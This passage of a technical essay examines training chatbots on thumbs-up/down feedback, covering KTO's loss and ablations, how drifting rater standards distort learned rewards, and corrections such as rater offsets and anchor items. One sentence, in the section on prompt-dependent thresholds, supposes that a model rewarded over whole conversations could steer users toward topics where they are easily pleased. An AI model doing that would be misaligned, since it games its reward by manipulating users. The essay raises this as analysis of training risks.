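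Some of this noise came not from users but from GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues used to find the feedback. In fully labelled conversations, it correctly sorted only 55% of messages into positive, negative or no feedback. Thumbs clicks don't need this step, so they may be less noisy than these results suggest. But Nie and colleagues, who worked with signals such as emoji reactions at Meta, found them noisy even after extensive filtering. They consider it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

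Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual evaluations miss its value. They took 500 good answers and had a language model rewrite each one four times, adding a different kind of error each time, such as swapping cause and effect. That model and a second one then tried to improve the faulty answers with varying amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

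| Feedback given | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a thumbs-down, and it raised the success rate by 3.4 points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller. These figures probably overstate how much real clicks would help. The simulated complaint was nearly always justified, because the researchers had inserted the error, whereas a real user may press thumbs-down on a sound answer after getting used to better ones.

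Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 real complaints. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it. For the cases where only the version written with feedback resolved the issue, they asked another language model which version was better. It chose the corrected version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The other verdicts included ties as well as wrong choices. If automated judges miss real corrections this often, Liu and colleagues' evaluations, which also used automated scoring, may have undervalued the feedback.

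The evidence from real complaints is weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. An automated grader decided whether each issue was resolved, and human judgments agreed with it only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the inserted errors, agreement was 0.81. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so it remains possible that feedback helps repair a single answer but adds little when a developer trains on thousands of them.

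I think the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A complaint can give a model information it would otherwise miss, but many complaints sorted by an unreliable detector make poor training data. Averages can also be informative even if single clicks aren't. Han and colleagues' heart-prediction model forecast how ten new versions of Meta's chatbot would change the rate of hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. Because such tests compare versions over the same period, any shift in standards shared by all users would mostly cancel out.

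None of this shows whether users' standards change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected personal wishes, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan, and kept only those that should apply to everyone. This removed about half of the complaints, probably including many where the user's own expectations mattered most.

### Records that could reveal a moving standard

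A company could test for reference dependence with its own logs, but it would need more than the click and the conversation.

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Time of the answer and of the click | To separate changes within an hour from changes over months |
| Exact model version and standing instructions | To find answers from a model that did not change |
| The user's earlier ratings | To compare people with themselves |
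| Earlier answers the user saw but did not rate | To estimate what the user had grown used to |
| Answers shown without a click | To measure who responds |
| Random assignment to a version | To rule out that demanding users chose the better model |

Estimating a user's reference point requires a record of the answers they saw but didn't rate, as well as their earlier ratings, because someone who rates one answer in two hundred also forms expectations from the other 199. Storing this history raises privacy concerns, and Anthropic, for example, unlinks rated conversations from user IDs. A company could keep some of the useful information by attaching a short summary to each rating before unlinking it, such as which versions of the chatbot the person had used in the past month.

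Companies already assign users to different models at random, so the main experiment would need little extra work. One group could use a stronger model for a month while another used a weaker one, and then both would switch to the same frozen model. If people judge answers against what they are used to, the group that had the stronger model should initially give the frozen model fewer thumbs-up than the other group, and the difference should shrink as both adapt. The company would also have to ask a random sample of each group for ratings, because a sudden drop in quality might change which users leave ratings as well as what they think of the answers.

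The GPT-4o rollback came close to being such an experiment. Within about five days, ChatGPT's users went from one version to a more flattering one and back. If they had quickly grown used to the flattery, the restored version should have received fewer thumbs-up in early May than it had in mid-April. News coverage would complicate the comparison, since it left some users with a new dislike of flattery. OpenAI has the ratings from both periods, but its account of the rollback doesn't give the approval rate for either.

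## A training method built on prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model directly on single good-or-bad labels, which makes it an obvious candidate for thumbs data. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after the psychologists behind prospect theory because its formula scores each answer relative to a reference point. However, KTO doesn't correct for raters whose standards shift, because that reference point describes the model rather than the rater.

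### From a label to a loss

KTO starts from the same implied reward as DPO, but leaves the factor β for a later step. For an answer y to a prompt x,

r = log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π_θ is the policy and π_ref the reference model. If training has made the answer 7.4 times as likely, r is 2. Long answers can have much larger rewards, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes. If every token in a 400-token answer becomes 10% more likely, r is about 38.

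The next ingredient is a baseline,

z0 = KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

which is the average implied reward of the answers that the policy itself would write. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and grows as the policy moves away. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose it on the assumption that people judge an answer in relation to all the answers the model could have given.

The difference r − z0 then goes through a value function. The original curve from prospect theory made training numerically unstable, so the researchers replaced it with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out in both directions:

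v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z0)) for a desirable answer,

v = λ_U · σ(β(z0 − r)) for an undesirable one.

β sets how quickly the curve flattens and is usually 0.1. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average of λ − v over all the examples, where λ is the weight for each example's label.

Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, z0 is 0.5 and an answer has an implied reward of 2. With a thumbs-up, v is σ(0.15), or 0.54, and the loss is 0.46. With a thumbs-down, v is 0.46 and the loss is 0.54. Training reduces the loss by making the answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down.

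Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the baseline, z0, forces the policy to learn what distinguishes a good answer from the other answers it might give. If the policy made the good answer more likely through a crude change that affected everything it writes, z0 would rise too and the loss would hardly improve.

Calculating z0 exactly would mean generating many new answers at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the small batch of examples it is already processing. It pairs each prompt with the next example's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer. It then sets z0 to the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or to zero if the average is negative. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, z0 is 0.5 for all four examples in the batch.

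The mismatch is deliberate, since a prompt's own answer is often in the dataset because it is unusually good or bad, which makes its reward unrepresentative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, and add that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards answers they had recently rated. The resemblance is loose, because the rater may never have seen the answers in a batch.

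### The baseline changes the size of a step

To see what z0 does, we can look at how strongly one example pulls on the model. Apart from the weight λ, the strength of the pull depends on the factor

β · σ(β(r − z0)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z0))).

This factor is always positive, so the label alone determines whether the pull is up or down. Training treats z0 as a fixed number at each step.

| Implied reward r | Baseline z0 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
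|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.010 |

In the second row the answer is below the baseline, but a thumbs-up still makes it more likely, almost as strongly as in the first row. In the third row the model already favours the answer so much that another thumbs-up has little effect, which is called saturation. A higher baseline, as in the last row, delays saturation. So z0 controls when an example stops affecting the model, but it never makes a thumbs-up count against an answer.

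KTO therefore takes every label at face value. If a share p of the raters who see an answer press thumbs-up, the net pull on that answer is the factor above multiplied by

λ_D · p − λ_U · (1 − p).

With equal weights, KTO pushes up an answer that gets more than 50% approval and pushes down one that gets less. The rental-contract summary from the threshold model had a 73% chance of a thumbs-up from new users and a 27% chance from users who had grown used to a better chatbot. KTO would push the summary up with a strength of 0.46 if the first group rated it, and down equally strongly if the second group did. z0 is the same in both cases if the model is at the same stage of training, and the formula has no term for the rise in the second group's standards.

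### The weight of a thumbs-down

Many descriptions of KTO say that it gives a thumbs-down more weight than a thumbs-up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a thumbs-down should affect training more because people feel losses more strongly, but it then lists default weights of 1.0 for both labels. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also describes KTO as weighting gains and losses asymmetrically.

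KTO's default weights are equal, which makes the curve symmetrical, so standard KTO has no loss aversion and doesn't use the 2.25 from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Recent users have often kept these defaults. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, sets both weights to 1.0, and *Bathys* (2026), which describes a web-search agent, also weights the two labels equally.

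Developers can make the weights unequal, but the result still differs from loss aversion in prospect theory. Prospect theory gives the larger weight to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO assigns weights by label, even if a desirable answer is currently below z0 or an undesirable one is above it. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the two ways of weighting to coincide by the end of training, when desirable answers should be above z0 and undesirable ones below it. They suggest that later versions could let the weight also depend on an answer's position relative to z0.

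They advise setting the weights so that desirable examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which generally gave the best results. Loss aversion would instead put more weight on the undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, their advice means a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that weighting undesirable examples more heavily might suit a task such as preventing toxic output.

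The advice concerns total weights, so it can still give a single thumbs-down more weight when thumbs-downs are rare. In data with four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, roughly the ratio in Claude's ratings, each thumbs-down would get between 2.7 and 4 times the weight of a thumbs-up. The extra weight would compensate for the imbalance, not reflect how people feel about losses. It would also raise the approval an answer needs before KTO makes it more likely, from 50% to between 73% and 80%.

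### What the 2024 ablations found

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral 7B. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In the last four rows, λ_D varies while λ_U stays at 1.

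| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Curve that flattens only for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line in place of the curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| λ_D = 0.5 (strongly favours avoiding losses) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2 (strongly favours gains) | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Removing the baseline lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, but barely changed them on two other tests, of general knowledge and programming. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, the 4.0 points amount to eight questions, few enough that chance could plausibly explain the drop. Changing the curve hurt performance far more than removing the baseline did.

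These scores only weakly support the advice to favour gains. A λ_D of 2 did much better than 0.5 on BBH but worse on GSM8K, and 0.75 beat 1.33 on BBH. Equal weights beat all four alternatives on both tests. The recommended range also draws on other experiments, in which the researchers deliberately unbalanced the data. A total weight ratio of four to three in favour of desirable examples worked best on three datasets, but an even balance worked best on UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the table.

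*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found clearer benefits from a baseline. It adapted KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in parallel, whereas most language models write one token at a time. Calculating z0 for a diffusion model takes too much computation, so the method used the average implied reward of the examples in the batch instead. An AI judge compared the trained model with the original, and the trained model's win rate was 5.3 to 9.3 points higher with this baseline than without it, depending on the training settings.

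Jindal and colleagues explain the benefit statistically. Subtracting a batch average keeps the scores near the steep part of the curve and makes the updates less erratic. This explanation doesn't involve a human reference point, and their baseline worked although it isn't the quantity Ethayarajh and colleagues derived from prospect theory. They also found that losing desirable examples hurt more than losing undesirable ones, even after they adjusted the weights to compensate. This suggests that the desirable examples contained more useful information, which is a separate matter from how much weight each should get.

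### Human-aware losses

KTO belongs to a family that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A training loss qualifies if we can write it as a weighted average of

v(r − reference point),

plus a constant that depends only on the data. The function v must never decrease, and the reference point must be the average implied reward over some chosen distribution of answers. DPO fits this definition. When it learns from a pair, the rejected answer's implied reward is the reference point for the chosen answer. PPO-Clip, a common reinforcement-learning method for training chatbots against a reward model, also fits.

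The definition is broad and requires less than the name "human-aware" suggests. A loss can qualify without anyone having measured what a rater expected, because every quantity in the definition comes from the dataset or from the probabilities of two language models. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that they modelled the name on "hardware-aware" programming and don't mean that a simple formula captures how people behave.

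The researchers compared two HALOs with two other methods on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters to see whether being a HALO matters. The HALOs did as well or better at every size, but the differences were statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. One of the HALOs was a simplified PPO that gave each preferred answer a reward of +1 and each rejected answer −1. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, which suggested that one-bit labels might be enough and led the researchers to develop KTO.

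### Labels made from comparisons

Most of the evidence for KTO in 2024 came from datasets of comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair and labelled the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. They call the assumption behind these labels naive, and a comparison doesn't show whether either answer was good enough.

A rater's shifting standards matter less when the rater compares two answers side by side, because the same threshold applies to both and largely cancels out. The researchers split such pairs into single labels that looked like thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks but still came from comparisons. The ablations used UltraFeedback, whose feedback was synthetic, so they involved no human standard.

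Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO depended on having both answers in each pair. They trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, and kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own in 63% of cases, compared with 65% for KTO with all the data and 60% for DPO. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the desirable examples. These results show that KTO doesn't need pairs as input. However, the remaining labels still came from comparisons, so the tests don't show how KTO would perform with raters who became stricter over time.

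### The case for robustness

Ethayarajh and colleagues give several reasons why KTO might do better than DPO with unreliable feedback. The simplest follows from saturation. Suppose someone presses thumbs-up by mistake on a terrible answer whose implied reward is already −40. With z0 at 0.5, the factor is about 0.002, so the click has almost no effect on KTO training. In DPO, if the two implied rewards in a pair differ by 40 in the wrong direction, the corresponding factor is 0.098, close to the maximum of 0.1. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the labels that most strongly contradict the model's implied rewards.

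However, a surprising label may be correct, so KTO can also ignore difficult examples that the model needs to learn from, and underfit. The researchers recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. They expect DPO to work better than KTO when preference data contains little noise and few contradictions.

One of their two theorems is that preferences alone can't reveal how much people value the answers, because comparisons have no zero point. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices or the best policy, but if the reference point is fixed, it does change how much people value the answers. With β = 1 and a reference point of zero, rewards of 2 and 1 have values of 0.88 and 0.73, while rewards of −1 and −2 have values of 0.27 and 0.12. In both cases, the first answer wins a comparison 73% of the time.

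Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. People preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. GPT-4 did so 65.2% and 60.0% of the time. But the theorem compares two reward functions that lead to the same best policy, so users would see the same answers under either one, and the theorem doesn't explain why one method should produce a more satisfying chatbot.

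The other theorem concerns raters who disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. If the reference model favoured B by more than 58 to 1, the trained model will still give the minority's answer more often. With a 51–49 split, the multiplier is only about 1.5, so this happens whenever the reference model favoured B by more than 1.5 to 1. KTO with equal weights raises the odds of the majority's answer at every update.

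The contrast between DPO and KTO is smaller than it sounds. DPO also moves the model towards A, but its best policy doesn't make A more likely than B. The result for KTO gives only the direction of each update, so it doesn't guarantee that A will become more likely than B before the updates become negligible. Its proof also assumes that A and B are the only possible answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

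KTO has a reputation for tolerating poor labels. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, describes it as suitable when undesirable responses are noisy, sparse or incompletely paired. But neither saturation nor majority rule protects much against raters whose standards shift. A rater who has become stricter is most likely to change their verdict on middling answers, which the model may have no strong tendency to produce or avoid. An answer whose implied reward is 10 below the baseline still has a factor of 0.020, about four-fifths of the maximum. If most raters have become stricter, most clicks on a decent answer will be thumbs-down, and KTO will follow the majority.

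### From money to text

Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the one for how people perceive the quality of text. They leave to future research which value functions and reference points describe raters, and how these vary from person to person and from subject to subject.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) extended the analogy without settling that question. The researchers wanted to know why models usually learn better from answers they write during training than from a fixed dataset. In their instruction-following tests, training on freshly written answers produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset, for KTO, DPO and a third method. They proposed that freshly written answers are closer to what people think the model is likely to produce. Prospect theory also holds that people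 overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and the researchers assumed that this distortion has the same shape for text as for money.

Liu and colleagues then changed the training formulas to regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and to limit how much any token's probability ratio could count. With both changes, training on the fixed dataset did as well as training on new answers. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. They justify this update by saying that the standard for judging a policy should change as the policy does.

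This standard moves, but on a schedule the programmer sets, and it follows the model's progress. A reward model had scored the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the experiment had no human raters whose standards could shift. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over to text, but they assume it does because their main aim is better training.

### KTO in 2025 and 2026

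Much of the recent work on KTO uses labels from automatic checks. Lin and colleagues, many of them at Meta, trained models on maths problems and labelled a solution desirable if its final answer matched the known one. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled programs by running tests on them. *Bathys* applies KTO to whole web searches before a stage of reinforcement learning. Its undesirable examples include wrong answers, timeouts and needless searching.

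All three compared KTO with a method that learns from pairs. Lin and colleagues used a variant of DPO called IRPO, and the other two used DPO. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | KTO | Method using pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, after one round of training | 8 billion | 56.2 | 58.2 |
| MATH-500, after three rounds | 8 billion | 60.6 | 55.4 |
| MATH-500, after one round (Llama 3.3) | 70 billion | 78.6 | 78.6 |
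| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.5 billion | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 billion | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 9 billion | 57.0 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 27 billion | 66.5 | 63.5 |

KTO performs well here, but its advantage is not uniform. The web-search results look best for KTO, partly because DPO made both models worse than they were before this stage. But the test had only 200 questions, and KTO's lead with the 27-billion-parameter model was just six questions. The two methods also used the same source data in different forms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

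More detailed labels also helped. Lin and colleagues had a language model mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, and adding these labels raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score after three rounds from 60.6% to 63.2%. Nechnech and colleagues labelled each function within a program and got small improvements on the harder programming tests. When they replaced the test results with an AI judge's verdicts, performance fell. The judge was too strict, agreeing with the tests on 94% of the functions that failed but only 52% of those that passed, and KTO could not correct for this.

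## What a moving standard does to the learned reward, and how to correct it

A reward model trained on thumbs uses the labels as given, as KTO does. It learns how often people approve of an answer, and its raw score is the log-odds of approval, the logarithm of the number of thumbs-up for each thumbs-down. In the threshold model the approval rate is σ(q − r), so the log-odds are exactly q − r. If the threshold r never changes, the learned reward is the quality q minus a constant, which doesn't affect rankings. If r does change, the effect on the reward depends on what r varies with.

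### A threshold that varies at random

Suppose each click comes with a fresh threshold, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, whatever the answer is. Averaged over many clicks,

P(thumbs-up) ≈ σ((q − m) / √(1 + πs²/8)).

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives this formula by replacing the logistic curve with a normal one that has the same slope in the middle, which makes the average easy to calculate, and then switching back. *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021) reports that the two curves never differ by more than 0.02, so the swap introduces little error.

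The learned reward is therefore (q − m) divided by the square root. It keeps 85% of its size if s is 1, 62% if s is 2 and 47% if s is 3. With s at 2, an answer one unit above the average threshold gets a thumbs-up 65.1% of the time, down from 73% with a fixed threshold. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) uses 3/π² instead of π/8, which gives 66.2%. Calculating the average numerically gives 64.8%, so π/8 is the better choice here.

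The amount of flattening is approximate, but the ranking of answers is exactly right. A better answer is more likely to get a thumbs-up at every threshold, so its average chance of a thumbs-up is also higher, whatever the distribution of thresholds.

Flattening still makes quality differences harder to detect. If the average threshold is 1, telling an answer of quality 2 from one of quality 1 takes about 2.6 times as many clicks when s is 2 as when the threshold is fixed. The flattened reward also pulls the policy less strongly against the KL penalty, as if the developer had raised β from 0.1 to 0.16. Lowering β would offset this if the flattening were the same for every task. But thresholds may vary more for poems than for arithmetic, and then training would improve poems less than their quality differences justify.

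### A threshold set by the prompt

People might be strict about medical questions and lenient about jokes. If r depends only on the prompt x, the learned reward is q(x, y) + h(x), where h(x) is −r(x). The best policy under the KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(reward / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers to x add up to 1. Adding h(x) to the reward multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(h(x)/β) for every answer to that prompt. It multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so the shift cancels and the best policy stays the same.

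| Answer | Quality | Threshold | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question, better answer | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Medical question, worse answer | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Joke, better answer | 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Joke, worse answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For both requests, the better answer scores 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, training therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 7.4 in both cases, even though users are far stricter about medicine.

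The cancellation fails when a developer compares scores across prompts. If the developer keeps only answers with a reward above 0.8 for further training, the better joke passes and both medical answers fail, although their quality is much higher. Meta's use of thumbs scores to help choose training examples could have this problem. KTO could too, since with equal weights it makes an answer more or less likely depending on whether its approval is above 50%.

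Training on whole conversations is also riskier than training on single answers, because a model's answers influence what the user asks next. A model rewarded over a whole conversation can earn more by steering people towards topics on which they are easily pleased.

### A threshold linked to the kind of answer

The ranking can go wrong when competing answers to the same prompt face different thresholds. If raters judge answers of kind A by a threshold r_A and answers of kind B by r_B, the learned gap between them is

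(q_A − q_B) − (r_A − r_B).

The worse kind comes out ahead if its threshold is lower by more than the difference in quality.

This can easily happen when a developer pools labels from different years. In an example with invented numbers, raters accept 70% of old-style answers in year one and 50% in year two, because their standards have risen. New-style answers exist only in year two, and raters accept 60% of them.

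| Style | Year one | Year two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| New | – | 60% | 60% |

If 90% of the old-style labels come from year one, the old style's pooled approval rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50%, or 68%. The reward model scores the old style higher, although the same raters approved of the new style more often in the only year they saw both.

The new style should lead by 0.41 in log-odds, but it trails by 0.35 in the pooled data. With β at 0.1, the correct reward would multiply the odds of writing in the new style by about 58, whereas the pooled reward multiplies the odds of writing in the old style by about 33. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. In this example, the order reverses whenever more than half the old-style labels date from year one, which is likely for any style that a company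 has used for a long time.

Factors other than time can link the threshold to the kind of answer. If raters judge by contrast, for example, corrections as a group face a lower threshold than first attempts.

### A threshold that follows the model

Users' standards may also rise because the model they use gets better. Suppose its average quality goes from 1 to 2 to 3 over three rounds of training, and users' threshold for approval goes from 0 to 1 to 2. Quality exceeds the threshold by 1 in every round, so approval stays at σ(1), or 73%. A developer who tracked approval alone would conclude that the last two rounds had not improved the model, and might stop training. The treadmill in Chatbot Arena's votes is similar.

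Within each round, the learned reward still ranks answers correctly because they all face the same threshold. Like the advantage in reinforcement learning, it measures how good each answer is relative to the model's usual answers. This becomes a problem when the developer pools labels from different rounds. Answers of quality 1 from the first round and quality 3 from the last both have 73% approval, so the labels give the reward model no basis for scoring the later ones higher.

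If the threshold lags behind quality, approval measures how fast the model is improving. Suppose users expect the quality they had six months ago. A model that gains 1 unit every six months then gets 73% approval. If progress slows to half a unit, approval falls to 62%, even though the model is still improving.

### Randomly flipped labels

Researchers often study unreliable feedback by flipping labels at random. Wu did this with 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers in which annotators had marked one as better, swapping the labels in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. He then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs.

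Wu looked at the reward margin, the average gap in score between the preferred answer and the other one. He estimated that flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and flipping 32.6% halved it in the larger. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, hardly changed at first.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model changed its verdict |
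|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that one label in ten was wrong. The changed verdicts in the last column are those that differ from the verdicts of a model trained on the original labels. Many of these changes must have corrected wrong verdicts, or accuracy would have fallen further.

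Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If raters prefer an answer with probability p and a share f of the labels flips at random, the answer wins in the data with probability f + (1 − 2f)p. The flips multiply its distance from 50% by 1 − 2f, so they halve that distance when f is 25%, a value between Wu's two estimates. Random flips therefore act much like a randomly varying threshold, shrinking the reward but preserving the order of the answers as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

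The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, either on the clearest cases (the pairs with the largest margins) or on the closest calls (those with the smallest). Flipping the clear cases left the margin largely intact, but flipping the close calls nearly eliminated it in both models. In the smaller model, flipping the close calls changed which response scored higher in 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random.

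He then tested whether a damaged reward model leads to worse answers. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a damaged reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the undamaged model scored that answer. With half the labels flipped, the picked answers were no better than ones chosen at random. But the damaged model's own scores still rose with the number of answers it could choose from, so a developer tracking those scores would have thought the answers were improving. Wu did not train a chatbot with the damaged rewards.

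Unlike random flips, a shift in the threshold mostly changes the labels of close calls, and it changes them all in the same direction. When r rises from 1 to 2, approval of an excellent answer (quality 5) falls only from 98% to 95%, while approval of a middling one (quality 1.5) falls from 62% to 38%. The changed labels are also concentrated among the answers rated after the rise.

In the invented two-year example, about 18% of the old-style labels in the pool are thumbs-up that should be thumbs-down by year-two standards, enough to reverse the ranking. If 18% of all year-two labels had flipped at random instead, the old style would have stayed at 50% and the new style would have dropped from 60% to 56%, still ahead. Wu argues that methods designed for random noise won't remove errors with this kind of structure. His own labels were comparisons, in which a moving threshold mostly cancels,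 so we can't use his percentages to estimate how much drift a model trained on thumbs could tolerate.

### Offsets for periods and raters

The most direct correction is to give each period and each rater a separate adjustment while fitting the reward:

log-odds of a thumbs-up = reward(x, y) + offset(period) + offset(rater).

The developer then discards the offsets and trains the chatbot on the reward alone. In the two-year example, the old style's log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0, so the offset for year two is −0.85. The new style got 60% under year two's stricter standard and would have got 78% in year one, so the reward now correctly ranks it above the old style.

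This works because a few raters judged old-style answers in year two. Without those labels, we couldn't tell whether the new style was worse than the old or had just been judged more strictly. We also need enough of them. With 1,000 labels for each style, only 100 old-style labels would come from year two, and the new style's 10-point lead would be just under twice its standard error. I think the easiest protection is to keep showing raters some old answers after a new model comes out.

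Using an offset means assuming that a shift applies equally to every kind of answer. If people became stricter about accuracy but stayed lenient about tone, a single offset for the year would correct some answers too much and others too little. It doesn't require assuming the direction of the shift, which is useful because standards can also fall. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

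Tests of offsets have so far focused more on measurement than on training. For example, the tests of Raj's personal baselines and of the monthly correction to Arena's votes don't show that a chatbot trained on the corrected reward gives better answers.

Raters who click often allow another approach, which needs no estimate of the threshold. Suppose a rater judges A and B in one sitting and gives exactly one of them a thumbs-up. The chance of approving A and rejecting B is proportional to e^(q_A − r), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to e^(q_B − r). The factor e^(−r) cancels, so

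P(A got the thumbs-up, given that only one did) = σ(q_A − q_B).

With qualities of 2 and 1, this is 73% whether the threshold is 1 or 3, the same as in a side-by-side comparison. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for matched groups of patients. It assumes that r doesn't change between the two clicks, so order effects within the sitting would still distort it. It also discards every pair in which both answers got the same verdict, which is half of them at a threshold of 1 and about two-thirds at a threshold of 3. A crowdworker with a queue of answers produces plenty of usable pairs, but most chatbot users click too rarely to produce enough.

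### Repeated anchor items

Offsets are easier to estimate if raters keep judging the same material. The developer can save a set of prompts and answers, mix them into the queue every month, and treat any change in how often raters approve the answers as a change in the raters.

The anchor set has to be fairly large. With 500 anchor ratings a month and approval around 60%, the difference between two months has a standard error of 3.1 points. A drift as fast as Arena's, 1.7 points a month, would take about four months to distinguish from chance. Anchors that nearly everyone likes are a poor choice, because their approval hardly changes when raters' threshold moves. The most sensitive anchors get about as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down.

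The method assumes that raters don't recognise the anchors and that they judge them as they judge everything else. But an old product name or outdated formatting may make an answer from 2024 look dated, even if raters haven't become stricter in general. The method is also hard to use with ordinary users, who want an answer to their own question, not a saved answer to somebody else's. A company would need a separate panel of raters, whose standards might not change in the same way as its customers' standards.

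Chen and colleagues recommend such anchors but have not tested them. They also propose that raters make a forced choice between the answers in every comparison and separately judge whether each answer is acceptable. The choice would provide the ranking, and the acceptability judgments would show how the threshold moves. I would prefer this for paid annotation, since it takes one extra click and separates the ranking from the threshold from the start.

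### Removing the influence of earlier items

Showing answers to each rater in a separate random order stops order effects within a single sitting from favouring particular answers, though each rating still contains an order effect. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) tried to remove this effect from the ratings themselves in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*. They started from the view that people can't make absolute judgments on a rating scale and instead rely on reference points from recent experience.

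If we knew how far an earlier answer had raised the threshold, we could add that amount back to the next rating. But the amount depends on the quality of the earlier answer, which we don't know because its rating depended on the answer before it. Mozer and colleagues therefore inferred the impressions behind a whole series of ratings together. They tested the method on judgments of length, where the true length is known, and it cut people's errors by more than 20%.

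The correction assumes that earlier items affect later ratings in a regular way, and that the researcher has chosen the right form for that effect, which is hard to guess. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) lists both positive and negative links between neighbouring ratings, but says the most common pattern is for later items to rank higher simply because they come later. A correction based only on the previous item would miss this pattern. It would also miss the pull towards the previous rating, which nearly cancelled the contrast effect in Huang and colleagues' study of faces.

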